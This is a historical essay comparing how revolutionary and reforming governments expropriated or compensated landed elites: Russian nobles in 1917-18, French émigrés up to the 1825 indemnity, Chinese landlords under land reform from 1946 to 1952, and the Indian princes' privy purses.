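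In June 1907 the government rewrote the election law in favour of the landed nobility. Haimson argues that nobles could then resist the government's reforms better than at any time since the late eighteenth century, and they used this power to obstruct plans to open up local government. Their political power grew even as their landholdings shrank, and it helped them refuse an offer for their rented land. They should perhaps have accepted, because the land was confiscated without compensation in 1917.

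### The confiscations of 1917 and 1918

In 1905 the tsar still had an army that would put down peasant risings. By the autumn of 1917 he had abdicated, the army was falling apart after three years of war, and peasants were seizing estates. The Bolsheviks took power in November, and the next day the Second All-Russian Congress of Soviets (councils of workers, soldiers and peasants) issued the *Decree on the Land* (1917). The decree abolished landlords' ownership "without any compensation" and gave local committees control of the estates, with their livestock, tools and buildings.

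Lenin told the congress that settling the land question could "pacify and satisfy" the poor peasants. He was largely legalising what they had already done. Summers (1918), the American consul general in Moscow, reported in *File No. 861.52/10* that most landowners had by then lost their homes to the unrest.

The congress attached a list of demands drawn from 242 local peasant petitions. Under these demands, nobody could own land or hire labour to farm it, and every citizen willing to work a plot personally would have the use of one. Former owners could have public support only while they adapted to their new circumstances. The land of ordinary peasants and Cossacks was exempt from confiscation. *Socializing the Land* (1918), a February law reprinted by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, again ruled out payment to former owners, whether "open or secret".

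According to the encyclopedia entry *Decree on Land*, 25 million peasant households received a total of about 150 million hectares. If nobles still owned roughly as much land as in 1911, they supplied less than a third of this total, or about two hectares per household. The rest came from the crown, the church and other owners.

A noble who had put his money into securities, as Becker describes, was hardly safer. At the end of December 1917 the government stopped all interest and dividend payments, and in early February it confiscated the shares of private banks, according to the list of decrees in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet History*. Two days later it published the Central Executive Committee's *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918), which cancelled all the loans of previous governments and their guarantees on other institutions' loans. The decree did not name the redemption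 bonds, but its terms were broad enough to cover those still outstanding.

The nobles' bonds can hardly have been the main target of the cancellation. The state owed about 60 billion roubles at the end of 1917, roughly three-quarters of it inside Russia. All the redemption loans ever made would have added up to about 2 percent of the domestic debt. Wartime inflation had also destroyed much of the bonds' value before the cancellation.

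The Bolsheviks made exceptions for small savers. Savings bank deposits were protected on paper, and people of small means could exchange up to 10,000 roubles of cancelled domestic bonds for a new Soviet loan. Local committees decided who qualified, and they could cancel even small holdings they judged unearned.

Later in 1918 the government took most private buildings in the cities. It also cancelled mortgages of 10,000 roubles or more on the confiscated property (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *Abolition of Private Real Estate*). An owner who had borrowed heavily and spent the money therefore lost less than one who had paid off his debts. Under restrictions on inheritance, relatives could generally take over a dead person's property only if it was worth no more than 10,000 roubles or consisted of things like a farmhouse and household furniture.

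Nobles lost their legal status in November 1917. The constitution of July 1918 took the vote from anyone who lived on unearned income such as interest or rent, along with private traders, employers who hired workers for profit, and priests. More than a million people, including many nobles, left Russia in the years after the revolution. Those who had money abroad could keep it, and families who stayed at least kept their education. Within Russia, the same government could take a noble's land, bonds, bank shares and town house, so spreading wealth among them did not protect it.

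The nobles' loss of function explains only part of the confiscation, since the same government also took factories from people who ran them and cancelled its debts to foreign lenders. But the peasants demanded that land go to whoever worked it, and a noble's role in governing the county did not count as working the land.

### What War Communism is evidence of

From 1918 to 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned food from peasants, banned private trade and planned to abolish money. The economy collapsed. Guive offers this period as evidence that an economy collapses when a state stops respecting property, but taking the nobles' land was only one of many possible causes.

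It was probably one of the smaller causes. According to Soviet figures for 36 provinces on the eve of the revolution, estate owners held about 17 percent of the combined land of owners and peasants, but only 7 to 9 percent of the sown area and 3.5 percent of the livestock. If all their farms had stopped producing, the sown area would have fallen by less than a tenth.

Many of the fields kept producing, because peasants who already rented them from landlords went on ploughing them with the same horses and no longer paid rent. Output was more at risk where the landlord ran a modern farm and the peasants divided up his machinery and cattle. Peasants recognised this danger in their own demands, which included keeping orchards, nurseries and other advanced farms whole under the state's protection. The loss of the estates may also have affected the towns more than the sown area suggests, since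 large farms tend to sell a larger share of what they grow.

Requisitioning did a different kind of damage because it took from people who were still producing. A peasant who expects officials to take his surplus has little reason to sow more than his family will eat. Nationalisation removed factory owners, many of whom were also the managers, and the ban on trade made it harder for the towns to get food legally. Armies were also fighting across a country that had already been through a world war. Nobody can say exactly how much each of these causes contributed to the collapse.

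In 1921 Lenin's government replaced requisitioning with a tax and allowed private trade again. Production recovered to roughly its pre-war level over the next several years, although the nobles got nothing back. The recovery shows that the economy could recover without restoring the old landlords, but because the civil war was ending at the same time, it does not show how much harm requisitioning had done by itself. War Communism is therefore good evidence that taking property from people who are still producing damages the economy, but it provides little evidence about the effects of taking it from rentiers.

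Guive's other point, that owners who watch an expropriation should fear they are next, fits the Russian peasants better. They took the estates in 1917 even though they had good reason to be afraid. The land decree exempted their own land from confiscation, but within months officials were requisitioning their grain, and from 1929 Stalin's government forced them into collective farms.

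## France's nobility from the abolition of feudal dues to the indemnity of 1825

French nobles lost much less in their revolution than Russian nobles did in theirs. They lost their feudal dues without compensation, but the state confiscated land mainly from people who had fled the country or whom its courts had condemned. Nobles who stayed and avoided condemnation usually kept their estates. In 1825 the restored monarchy compensated families whose land the state had sold.

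### Land, dues, offices and pensions

France had about 210,000 nobles in 1780, or 0.8 percent of the population, according to Piketty's *Capital and Ideology*. They collected feudal dues and owned land, which they mostly let to farmers and sharecroppers. Many also held offices, such as judgeships, which they had bought from the crown and could sell or leave to their children, and the best connected drew royal pensions. The mix of income varied widely by region. Dues made up about 5 percent of noble income around Bordeaux but 63 percent a little further north, in Aunis and Saintonge, so abolishing them could ruin some nobles while hardly affecting others.

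The revolutionaries treated each source of income differently. The National Assembly stopped the sale of offices in August 1789 and promised to repay the holders. For many posts, it based the repayment on the value the holder had declared for a tax introduced in 1771, so a judge who had understated the value to save tax now received less. It paid much of the money in assignats, a paper currency backed by land confiscated from the church. A judge who quickly spent his assignats on church land could profit, but any he kept were almost worthless by 1796. The Assembly also cancelled the old royal pensions and granted new ones only for service to the state.

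Nobles who had lent to the government also lost money, as did all its other lenders. In 1797 the government kept paying interest on a third of its debt and redeemed the other two-thirds in bonds whose value promptly collapsed (Leuchter 2017, *The Most Sacred Right of All*).

### From a buyout to outright abolition

In the summer of 1789 peasants in many regions stopped paying dues, attacked manor houses and burned the lords' records. The Assembly responded in August with decrees announcing that it "entirely destroys the feudal regime". The decrees ended serfdom, the lords' courts and their hunting monopoly without compensating the lords, but peasants had to go on paying most other dues until they bought them out.

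A law of March 1790 divided feudal dues into two groups. Dues that came from personal subjection, such as a serf's obligations, ended at once, while those a lord had charged in return for granting land counted as his property. The law presumed that ordinary dues on land belonged to the second group. A peasant who disagreed had to prove otherwise, generally from documents that the lord owned.

In May 1790 the Assembly set the price of redeeming feudal dues at 20 times their annual value for dues in money and 25 times for dues in crops. Invested at 5 percent interest, the first would replace a lord's whole income from the dues, and the second would give him a quarter more. On paper, these terms were better than those the Japanese government gave any samurai whose stipend could not already be sold, and better than those a Russian landlord got in a forced redemption.

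Few peasants bought out their dues. A peasant who owed 10 livres a year had to find 200, or roughly 200 days' wages for a labourer, and the Assembly offered him no loan like those Russian peasants later got. He also had to buy out the occasional charges along with the yearly ones, so he might have to pay to end a fee on selling his land even if he never meant to sell it. Lords could no longer sue him in their own courts, and the villagers now elected the local officials who were supposed to make him pay.

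In June 1792 the Legislative Assembly, which had replaced the National Assembly, abolished the occasional charges unless the lord could produce the original deed showing that he had granted land in return. In August it extended this rule to nearly all dues. Lords now had the burden of proof, and most could not meet it. A family that had collected a due for 300 years seldom had the original contract, if one had ever existed, and many archives had burned in 1789. On 17 July 1793 the next assembly, the Convention, abolished the remaining feudal dues even where the lord had a deed, and ordered the deeds burned. It left ordinary rents on leased land in place.

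Tocqueville argued that peasants hated paying lords who no longer governed them. This may explain why they refused to pay. It does not explain the timing of the August 1792 decree, because the lords had already stopped governing by 1790, when the Assembly promised them full price for their dues. The government's position had changed since then. France was now at war with Austria and Prussia and needed peasants as soldiers and taxpayers. Many lords were across the frontier with the enemy. The king, who might have vetoed the decree, had been overthrown two weeks earlier. Keeping the 1790 promise would have meant sending troops to collect dues for these lords from villages that were supplying the army.

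Breaking the promise also cost the state little, since it had never put up any of the money. Commoners who had bought lordships lost their dues, as nobles did, but many other landowners lost nothing and some gained. Landowners no longer owed the church its tithe, and a law of March 1791 let them add its value to their tenants' rents. A noble with large leased farms and few dues could therefore get back part of what the Revolution cost him.

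### The émigrés' estates

In 1792 the state began seizing the property of émigrés, the people who had fled the Revolution. The historian Donald Greer estimated their number at about 129,000, and most were not nobles. The Cud, an online magazine, gives the number of noble émigrés as 16,431. This is 8 percent of the nobility if Piketty's total is right, or about 14 percent on the magazine's own total of 110,000 to 120,000. Many more families than this were affected, because the state also claimed from parents who had stayed in France the share of their property that an émigré child would have inherited.

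Families found ways to limit their losses. Some wives who stayed behind divorced their husbands to claim their own property. Relatives, stewards and tenants bid at the auctions and held the land until the owner came back, though a steward who had bought in his own name did not have to return it. Buyers could pay in instalments, in assignats that kept losing value, so a family that could raise some cash might recover an estate for a fraction of its worth.

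Nobles also bought land that the state had taken from others. In the Normandy department of Eure, they owned nearly a quarter of the land before the Revolution. Bodinier found that they first added to their holdings by buying church property, then lost land through emigration, and were left weakened but not ruined.

Napoleon's amnesty of 1802 let most émigrés return but barred them from challenging any sale. *Napoleon, the last émigrés and the limits of amnesty* describes six groups the amnesty excluded, including rebel leaders and officers in enemy armies. Many of those who returned recovered land that the state had not yet sold, so how much a family got back depended partly on whether anyone had bought its land.

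Robert Forster's *The Survival of the Nobility during the French Revolution* (1967) gives the best-known estimate of the overall damage. It estimates that an average provincial noble family's real income fell by about a third, from 8,000 to 5,200 francs a year (a franc was worth almost the same as the old livre). The estimate is based on scattered local studies whose results varied widely, so the average is rough and few families may have resembled it. Historians often add that about a fifth of noble land changed hands. If nobles owned a quarter of France, as they did of the Eure, this was only 5 percent of the country.

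Alfred Cobban went further, holding that nobles owned virtually the same share of French land after 1815 as before 1789, according to Pilbeam's (2021) summary. The two views can be reconciled. Nobles could have lost a fifth of their land during the 1790s and still, as a group, got most of it back through relatives and agents, or made up for it with church land. But the nobles who bought land were not always the ones who had lost it, so a stable total would hide the losses of individual nobles.

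The land did not go mainly to poor peasants either. Most buyers took small lots, but the large lots made up more of the land. Leuchter cites one estimate that the peasantry's holdings rose by only about 3 percent.

Economists have recently compared districts to see how the sales affected farming. Finley, Franck and Johnson, in *The Effects of Land Redistribution* (2021), found higher farm productivity in the 1840s and 1850s where the state had auctioned more church land, and attributed it to the larger holdings that the auctions had created. By contrast, Franck and Michalopoulos, in *Emigration during the French Revolution* (2017), found that places many émigrés had left had fewer big landowners and smaller farms, and were poorer during the nineteenth century, though richer by the late twentieth. To separate the effect of emigration from other differences between places, the study used local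 temperatures in the summer of 1792, which affected the level of violence and therefore how many people fled. In both studies, the effect on output seems to come from changes in farm size, and neither gives much reason to think that confiscation had frightened the remaining owners out of investing.

### Why the king left the buyers alone

Louis XVIII, a brother of the executed king, returned in 1814 with the support of the powers that had defeated Napoleon. The émigrés had good reason to expect their land back, but his constitution, the Charter, declared all property inviolable, expressly including property that the Revolution had confiscated and sold. Some of this land had since changed hands several times, and taking it back would have turned a large and well-armed part of the country against a new king whose hold on power was weak.

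In December 1814 the government returned the confiscated property it had not yet sold, except what was in public use. Count Ferrand, the minister who introduced the bill, hinted that the king would like to do more. The price of government bonds fell sharply over the following week, though Ferrand had not threatened bondholders. This is some of the better evidence for Guive's claim that an attack on one group's property alarms other owners. In this case, though, the alarm protected the buyers of confiscated land and hurt the nobles who had lost it.

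The government even prosecuted a royalist lawyer, Nicolas Bergasse, for an 1821 pamphlet arguing that the confiscated land still rightly belonged to the émigrés. The state charged him with violating the Charter. His counsel argued that he had really been asking for compensation, and the jury acquitted him.

Marshal Macdonald, who had fought for Napoleon, had already proposed compensation to the upper chamber in December 1814. He started from 900 million francs of lost property and subtracted 300 million for the owners' debts and another 300 million for taxes they would have paid. He then took only a third of the remainder, or 100 million, because the state had defaulted on two-thirds of its own debt in 1797. Napoleon's return from Elba interrupted the plan.

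### How the indemnity worked

The chief minister, Villèle, first tried to make bondholders pay for an indemnity. The 5 percent government bonds were trading above their face value, which suggested that the state could borrow for less. In 1824 he proposed that holders must take their money back or exchange their bonds for new 3 percent bonds, priced at 75 francs for each 100 of face value. Someone with 100 francs of the old bonds would have received 133 francs of the new ones, and his yearly interest would have fallen from 5 francs to 4. Across the whole debt this would have saved about 28 million francs a year, very nearly the cost of the indemnity.

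Annette Saunier, an elderly bondholder in Paris, calculated in an open letter that the minister would earn seventy thousand curses a day. The lower chamber passed the bill, but the peers rejected it by 128 votes to 98. Many royalists wanted to compensate the émigrés, but not by cutting other people's income from property.

In January 1825 Villèle proposed a new version that made the exchange of bonds optional. The state would issue new 3 percent bonds to the former owners and bear the cost. Franke reports in *Die Emigranten der Französischen Revolution und die Debatte um eine Entschädigung* that the liberal deputy Girardin accused the chamber of judging its own case, since three-quarters of its members came from the old privileged orders. Ultra-royalists complained that the bill gave too little. They wanted the land returned and the indemnity paid to its buyers. The bill became law in April.

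The law provided 30 million francs of interest a year, in five yearly instalments of 6 million. At 3 percent, this is the interest on

30 ÷ 0.03 = 1,000 million francs,

hence the popular name, "the émigrés' billion". The low rate was useful to Villèle. A billion francs of 5 percent bonds would have cost the treasury 50 million a year, and the new bonds also helped to establish the cheaper kind of debt that he had wanted in 1824.

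Officials valued each loss by one of two rules, depending on when the state had sold the property. From the spring of 1795, the state had recorded a property's 1790 income before selling it, and for these sales the former owner received bonds with a face value of 18 times that income. For earlier sales, he received the auction price, converted from assignats into coin at their value in his department on the day of the sale. The state subtracted any debts it had paid on his behalf.

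If an estate brought in 10,000 francs in 1790 and the state sold it under the later procedure, the owner or his heirs received bonds with a face value of 180,000 francs. These paid 5,400 francs a year, or 54 percent of the old income. At Villèle's price of 75, the bonds would have sold for 135,000 francs, or 13.5 times the estate's income in 1790. Under the earlier procedure, the amount depended on the auction price. If the same estate had sold for 300,000 francs in assignats when they were worth 30 percent of their face value, the family received bonds with a face value of 90,000 francs, which paid 2,700 francs a year.

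Neither family received anything for the thirty or so years of income it had missed. The law covered only land and buildings, so it paid nothing for feudal dues, furniture or defaulted government bonds. Even so, the émigrés did far better than they would have under Macdonald's plan. The final awards were bonds with a face value of about 867 million francs, paying about 26 million a year in interest. At 75 percent of face value, they were worth about 650 million.

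Most recipients did not use the money to rebuild great estates. According to the historian André Gain, whose work Leuchter summarises, the price of the bonds fluctuated too much to make buying land easy, and many nobles of middling wealth preferred to live in towns. Existing owners of confiscated land probably gained as well, because the indemnity eased the doubts about their title that had kept the land's price down. The payments remained unpopular. In 1830, 1848 and 1851, governments considered making recipients repay them, but never did.

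The émigrés obtained the indemnity of 1825 through political power, which they had regained only because foreign armies defeated Napoleon. They had no more military or economic function than in 1793, when nobody in power would have paid them anything.

### Noble fortunes in Paris

France has taxed estates since 1791, and before 1902 the rates were so low that heirs had little reason to cheat. In *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal used the tax registers to collect the estates of everyone who died in Paris in ten separate years between 1807 and 1902. They counted how many of the largest estates belonged to nobles, including those whose titles Napoleon or the restored kings had created.

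The noble share of top estates rose from 1807 to 1847 and then fell. Figures in Piketty's later book, based on noble names, start earlier. Nobles left about 50 percent of the largest 0.1 percent of inheritances in 1780. Their share fell to 25 percent in 1810 and rose again to 40 to 45 percent between 1815 and 1848.

Some of this recovery would have happened without government help. In 1807 part of the old nobility was still abroad, so its movable wealth did not appear in the Paris registers. Paris property was also unusually cheap, because the state had put so many convents and monasteries on the market. The noble share would have risen as exiles came home and prices recovered. Gifts from Napoleon and the indemnity raised it further, but it is hard to say by how much. Government bonds were exempt from the estate tax until 1850, so the records probably missed any indemnity bonds that a family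 still held when its head died in the 1830s or 1840s, and nobles may have recovered more than the figures show.

By 1902 nobles accounted for about 13 percent of the top 1 percent of Paris estates and over 25 percent of the top 0.1 percent, although they were less than 1 percent of the population. Piketty's book puts their share of the top 0.1 percent at about 10 percent by the end of the century. These estimates of the top 0.1 percent differ by only five or six people, since about 36,000 adults died in Paris in 1902 and the top 0.1 percent was 36 of them. The 13 percent figure is more reliable because it represents about 47 of 364 estates.

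The nobility's share of wealth later fell mostly because industrial and financial fortunes grew very fast after the 1860s. The richest 1 percent's share of the wealth Parisians left at death rose from 51 percent in 1807 to 72 percent in 1913.

Most of the richest people in 1913 were rentiers, typically in their seventies or eighties. They lost much of their wealth to two world wars, inflation and the Depression, and by 1947 the top 1 percent's share had fallen to 38 percent. Piketty and colleagues think progressive taxes then kept the rich from rebuilding their fortunes. The top rate of estate tax rose from 5 percent in 1902 to 35 percent by the mid-1930s.

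## China's landlords and the land reform of 1946 to 1952

Between 1946 and 1953 the Chinese Communist Party took rural landlords' land without paying for it. Most landlord families survived and received small plots to farm, but the party treated them and their children as class enemies until about 1979.

Chinese landlords were ordinary owners without titles or serfs, and a farmer who saved enough could become one. Sons divided their father's land, so large estates were hard to keep together for long. DeMare's *Production in Revolution* describes a fluid society in which villagers hoped to earn enough to let others work their fields. Mises had argued that owners of this kind had little reason to fear the fate of feudal estates. The Chinese landlords, who fared worse than the French lords, are therefore a better test of his view.

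### What landlords did for the villages

Landlords lent grain and money, often at high interest, to families that had run short. Richer families also supplied many of the men who dealt with officials over taxes, settled quarrels, managed temple and clan land, paid for schools and organised militias. Landlords contributed less to farming. In the most advanced regions, one person often owned the subsoil and collected rent, while another owned the topsoil and the right to cultivate it. The historian Pomeranz finds that topsoil owners seem to have made most of the improvements.

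The landlords' public roles weakened in the decades before 1946. In 1905 the government abolished the imperial examinations, which had given educated rural families a route into office. Many landlords moved to the towns for comfort or safety and left agents to collect the rent. Warlords, and later the Nationalist government, kept raising taxes. In parts of the north, respected villagers gave up local office because they did not want to press their neighbours for money, and men who collected taxes for profit took their place. After Japan invaded in 1937, anyone who kept order in an occupied village risked becoming a collaborator.

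Landlords still had power. DeMare notes that the Nationalists increasingly relied on them to run the countryside. *A documentary Study of Chinese landlordism* disputes the idea that their control was bound to decay, since revolutionaries like Mao Zedong had to work so hard to destroy it by force.

### How much land they owned

In December 1947 Mao told party leaders, in *The Present Situation and Our Tasks*, that landlords and rich peasants were about 8 percent of rural households and usually held 70 to 80 percent of the land. Rich peasants worked their own farms but also hired labour, lent money or rented out fields. Mao's claim was politically useful because it meant more than 90 percent of households could unite against a small minority.

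Liu Shaoqi, another senior leader, repeated the 70 to 80 percent figure in a report published with the Central People's Government's *The Agrarian Reform Law of the People's Republic of China* (1950). But he also gave a more detailed breakdown, in which landlords and public bodies together held 30 to 50 percent of the land and rich peasants held 10 to 15 percent. These shares add up to 40 to 65 percent, including the land of temples, clans and schools.

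The amount of land that changed hands also suggests that Mao's figure was too high. According to commonprogram.science, a website on the early People's Republic, the government had redistributed 47 percent of arable land by 1952. Adding 10 to 15 percent for land that rich peasants kept gives roughly 60 percent, again including public land. *Beyond Malthus and Ricardo* uses a national survey and three Japanese village studies from the 1930s to dispute the common view that rural incomes were very unequal and becoming more so. Conditions varied by region. In Shanxi, in the north, small owners were most common, and villagers quarrelled more with officials over taxes than with landlords over rent.

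### From settling accounts to equal shares

During the war against Japan, the Communist Party had only reduced rents and interest, because it wanted landlords on its side. On 4 May 1946 it issued a directive, printed in Liu Shaoqi's *Selected Works*, to transfer land to the people who farmed it. One method it recommended was "settling accounts", in which peasants added up what a landlord had taken from them through rent, interest and seizures, and he sold land to repay them. Landlords paid compensation instead of receiving it, and most of the peasants got deeds that the landlords had drawn up.

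The directive told officials to treat small landlords considerately, leave shops and factories alone, and generally avoid killing people. Liu said in 1947 that calling for equal division of land a year earlier would have been a mistake, because the country wanted peace and people would have blamed the party for the civil war.

Full-scale war between the Communists and the Nationalists began in July 1946. The Outline Land Law of October 1947 ordered villages to pool all their land and divide it equally among everyone, including landlords. The law also told peasant associations to take the landlords' animals, tools, houses and grain. Activists had already begun to attack middle peasants, who lived mainly by their own labour, and they tortured and killed people while hunting for buried valuables.

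Party leaders then slowed the reform. In February 1948 Mao, in *Essential Points in Land Reform in the New Liberated Areas*, told officials to allow two or three years for it and to begin with the landlords alone. Mao also admitted that in one region officials had wrongly classed working people as landlords or rich peasants. Deng Xiaoping, then a political commissar in the army, reported that in the Dabie Mountains of central China the party had divided land before it could protect the recipients, and that Nationalist troops, landlords and rich peasants had concentrated their counter-attacks on areas where reform had gone well.

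The law of June 1950, passed after the Communists had won the mainland, was milder. It confiscated landlords' fields, draught animals, farm tools, surplus grain and surplus rural houses, but not their other property. It protected their businesses and the land that rich peasants farmed themselves. Liu said the party had allowed harsher measures in wartime because it needed poor peasants to fight and supply grain, but now it needed production. He also expected that landlords would hide their other valuables if the state tried to seize them, and that peasants would tear villages apart looking for them.

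By then the party had largely finished land reform in areas with 145 million rural people, mostly in the north. Areas with another 264 million remained, mainly in the centre and south. The party planned to cover 100 million of them in the first winter and most of the rest by the end of 1952. It finished in the spring of 1953, leaving out many minority areas.

### How a village divided its land

A work team of party officials, soldiers and students came to the village, organised a peasants' association, looked for poor villagers willing to lead, and then classified every family.

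Under the rules, a family counted as working if at least one member did essential farm work, such as ploughing or reaping, for four months a year. A family that lived on rent and did less than this was a landlord family. Directing hired workers did not count, so the party did not recognise organising production as a function. It classed an owner who managed a farm well as a landlord, just like one who only collected rent.

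Rich peasants did work, so the rules separated them from middle peasants by the share of their income that came from what the party called exploitation. Officials looked at income from the three years before the Communists arrived. The limit for middle peasants was 15 percent under the 1933 rules, and the government raised it to 25 percent in 1950.

One official example was a family that produced 675 silver dollars' worth of goods a year. It also gained 60 dollars from a hired man's labour and 75 from interest on loans. Its share was

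(60 + 75) ÷ (675 + 60 + 75) = 135 ÷ 810 = 0.167,

or 16.7 percent. The example classed the family as rich peasants under the old limit. Under the new one they would have been middle peasants.

Families could contest their classification at a village meeting and appeal to a county tribunal within 15 days. But a harsh classification gave their neighbours more land to share. A villager could now do better by denouncing a neighbour than by growing more grain, and DeMare calls this new way of making a living "political labour".

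Villagers then denounced landlords in public. *Righteous Revolutionaries* (Javed, 2022) describes armed guards leading a landlord before a crowd, where villagers accused him of past wrongs, others shouted slogans, and the crowd recommended a punishment. The 1950 law banned beatings and indiscriminate killing but also set up tribunals to punish "hated despotic elements", and violence continued.

Finally, the association took the landlord's property and divided it. If a landlord family of five owned 100 mu (a mu is a sixth of an acre) and the local share was 2 mu per person, the family kept 10 mu and now had to farm it themselves.

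### Long Bow

The best-known account of village land reform is *Fanshen* (1966) by the American writer William Hinton, who spent the spring and summer of 1948 in the village of Long Bow, Shanxi. The richest man there, Sheng Ching-ho, owned only about 23 acres, but he also lent money, distilled liquor and had served as village head. Early in 1946 villagers beat him until he gave up buried silver, and he fled. Hinton wrote that crowds beat at least a dozen people to death and that the village wrongly took property from some hardworking small farmers. A work team came in 1948 expecting to find more landlord wealth, but there was little left to divide.

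Hinton sympathised with the revolution but did not hide its violence. He arrived about two years after the worst of it and reconstructed events from local records and interviews with participants, so victims who had died or fled could not give their side. *Land Wars* (2019), a later history of the campaigns, describes *Fanshen* as one of several books that followed a plot Mao had set out in the 1920s, in which poor peasants awaken and overthrow evil landlords.

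Systematic records now exist for some places, but none cover the whole country. *New perspectives on communist land reform* uses village reports and thousands of individual records of confiscation and violence from Shuangcheng, a north-eastern county of 500 villages and 80,000 households.

### The land and the dead

*Land Reform and Collectivization (1950-1953)*, a page on a website about Chinese posters, reports that 300 million peasants received a total of 700 million mu (about 47 million hectares) of redistributed land, an average of 2.3 mu, or about two-fifths of an acre, each. Noellert (2020), in *Power over property*, gives a similar total of "over 40 million" hectares.

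Estimates of deaths range from hundreds of thousands to several million, depending partly on which deaths they count:

- Official records give 712,000 executions between 1950 and 1953 in a campaign against "counterrevolutionaries" that overlapped with land reform. This is a count of executions, but it includes alleged spies, bandits and sect leaders who were not landlords. It leaves out everyone killed before 1950, and it would also miss suicides and people whom crowds beat to death.
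- *Land Reform and Collectivization* says that about one million landlords were executed. One execution per village would give a similar number, since China had roughly a million villages.
- Estimates of 2 million or more generally assume several deaths per village. Philip Short's biography of Mao, for example, says that nearly every village selected at least one landlord, and usually several, for public execution.

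The higher estimates are weaker because they multiply a guess about the typical village by a very large number of villages, which differed greatly. A total of about a million deaths is plausible, but the true number could be as low as half that or as high as twice that. A million deaths would be about 3 percent of the 33 million people in landlord and rich peasant families, if Mao was right that these were 8 percent of the rural population. The share among landlords alone would be higher.

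### Why the party paid nothing and wanted a crowd

The Communist Party saw rent as something landlords had taken from peasants, so in its view the landlords were the debtors. A Russian-style buyout would also have left poor peasants making yearly payments for decades, when the party wanted them to fight for it and then produce more. The Nationalists paid landlords for their land in Taiwan soon afterwards, but on the mainland the Nationalists, who had been the landlords' main protector, had lost the war, and nobody could make the new government pay.

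Factory owners got better terms than landlords. When the state took over private industry in 1956, it began paying them 5 percent a year on the assessed value of their businesses, and it continued until 1966. Many stayed on as managers. The state still needed their skills, which probably helps explain why it paid them and not the landlords.

Javed argues that, besides taking land, the party wanted to destroy local rivals to its authority and bind villagers to the new state. It could have taken the land by sending officials to change the titles. When villagers publicly accused a landlord of cruelty, they learned to see him as an enemy and the party as the defender of decent people. Taking part also gave them more reason to fear his return. Mao said in 1947 that land reform had made the areas behind the army's lines more secure.

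The landlords are an awkward example of a displaced elite because, although they had lost much of their usefulness, the party attacked them partly for the influence they still had. Economic usefulness did not reliably protect people either. Rich peasants were among the most productive farmers, yet the party let activists seize their land while it needed soldiers, then protected them in 1950 when it needed grain.

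The confiscations did frighten other owners, as Guive's argument predicts. Xi Zhongxun, a regional party leader, wrote to Mao that hardworking peasants were afraid to prosper in case jealous neighbours attacked them next. Many farmers held back until they believed the redistributions had ended, then worked hard again.

### Labels that children inherited

The government recorded a class label for every family, and children inherited their father's label. A boy born after the state had taken his family's land could grow up poor and still be classed as a landlord. Officials had promised to review landlords' status after five years of farm work, but they never did.

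*The Impact of Class Labels on Life Chances in China* (Treiman and Walder, 2018) measured the labels' effects using a 1996 survey of 6,090 adults. It sorted the labels into four groups. "Red" families had served the revolution, "working" families were mostly workers and poorer peasants, and "middle" families included middle peasants and white-collar staff. "Bad" families, 3.6 percent of the population, were mostly landlords, rich peasants and capitalists, but also included political offenders.

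The labels matched families' economic histories only loosely. Among people with bad labels, 26 percent reported that a parent or grandfather had rented out land in 1948, and 38 percent reported that one had hired farm labour. Some respondents may not have known their family's history, and some families had received the label for other reasons.

The table shows the percentage who entered each level of school, among those who had completed the level before.

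| Level entered | Red | Working | Middle | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 99 | 77 | 85 | 88 |
| Junior high | 90 | 75 | 73 | 64 |
| Senior high | 79 | 42 | 44 | 42 |
| University | 17 | 7 | 13 | 14 |

People with bad labels were less likely than any other group to go on to junior high. They entered senior high at about the same rate as the working group, but more of them went to vocational schools. Those who finished senior high were no longer at a disadvantage, perhaps because only very strong students had got that far. The figures for the upper levels are rough, since only 80 people with bad labels had completed junior high.

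The label did more lasting damage to careers that depended on political trust. Only 6 percent of people with bad labels had joined the party, compared with 20 percent of those with red labels. People with bad labels were also much less likely than those with working labels to become officials or managers, and the gap grew when Treiman and Walder compared people with similar parents and education. During the Cultural Revolution, the authorities sent people with bad labels to the countryside at much higher rates than anyone else. They did better in the professions, and by 1996 their household incomes were well above those of people with working labels.

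The government formally lifted the stigma in 1979, although schools kept asking for the class label until 1987. For most outcomes, Treiman and Walder found little difference between the periods before and after 1979, so families could still suffer from the label long after the official change.

### What happened to the new owners

The 1950 law promised title deeds to the new owners and recognised their right to farm, buy, sell and rent out land. Within a few years the party pushed them into collective farms. By the end of 1956 nearly all peasant households belonged to one, and most of these collectives paid members only for their work, not for the land they had brought in.

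The peasants who now owned the land were in a much stronger position than the landlords had been, because they farmed it, made up most of the population and held deeds from the government in power. In France, Louis XVIII had left the buyers of confiscated land alone because he could not risk turning them against him. The Chinese government had much less to fear, since it had defeated the Nationalists and destroyed the landlords' local power. It also controlled the peasants' associations and militias that had carried out land reform, so the peasants had no independent organisation to defend their deeds.

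## Guarantees to former rulers in India, China and Germany

Between 1947 and 1949 India's princes gave up their states in return for tax-free incomes, which India stopped paying in 1971. The Chinese Republic made a similar promise to the last emperor in 1912 and broke it in 1924. Germany's princes received no such promise when they lost their thrones in a revolution, yet many of them kept much of their property.

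A government that buys a ruler's consent needs it only once. The ruler can refuse, stall or turn to a rival before he signs, but once he has handed over his army, police and treasury, he cannot take them back if the payments stop. He then depends on the government's sense of obligation, or on someone else who can make it pay.

### What India's princes signed away

Princes ruled 48 percent of the territory of the new India and 28 percent of its people, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993). They had governed their states under the British Crown's supervision. When the British left in August 1947, the princes could in theory join India, join Pakistan or become independent. Almost all quickly signed an agreement that gave India control of defence, foreign affairs and communications. Over the next two years Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister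 in charge of the states, and his chief official, V. P. Menon, persuaded them to hand over their remaining powers. About 554 states became 14 administrative units.

In return, each prince kept his title, his privileges and his private property, and received a yearly payment called a privy purse. It had to cover all his family's expenses, including palaces and weddings. The usual formula gave him 15 percent of the first 100,000 rupees of his state's annual revenue, 10 percent of the next 400,000 and 7.5 percent of anything above that, up to a limit of 1 million rupees. For a state with a revenue of 2 million rupees, the purse was

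15,000 + 40,000 + 112,500 = 167,500 rupees,

or 8.4 percent of revenue. Rulers of a few large states got more than the limit, but only for their own lifetimes. The Maharaja of Mysore received 2.6 million rupees a year, while the ruler of tiny Kurundwad received 49,720.

The purses came to about 58 million rupees a year, under 2 percent of the central government's current spending in 1950. Menon thought this was cheap. The states' cash balances alone came to 770 million rupees, enough to pay the purses for 13 years.

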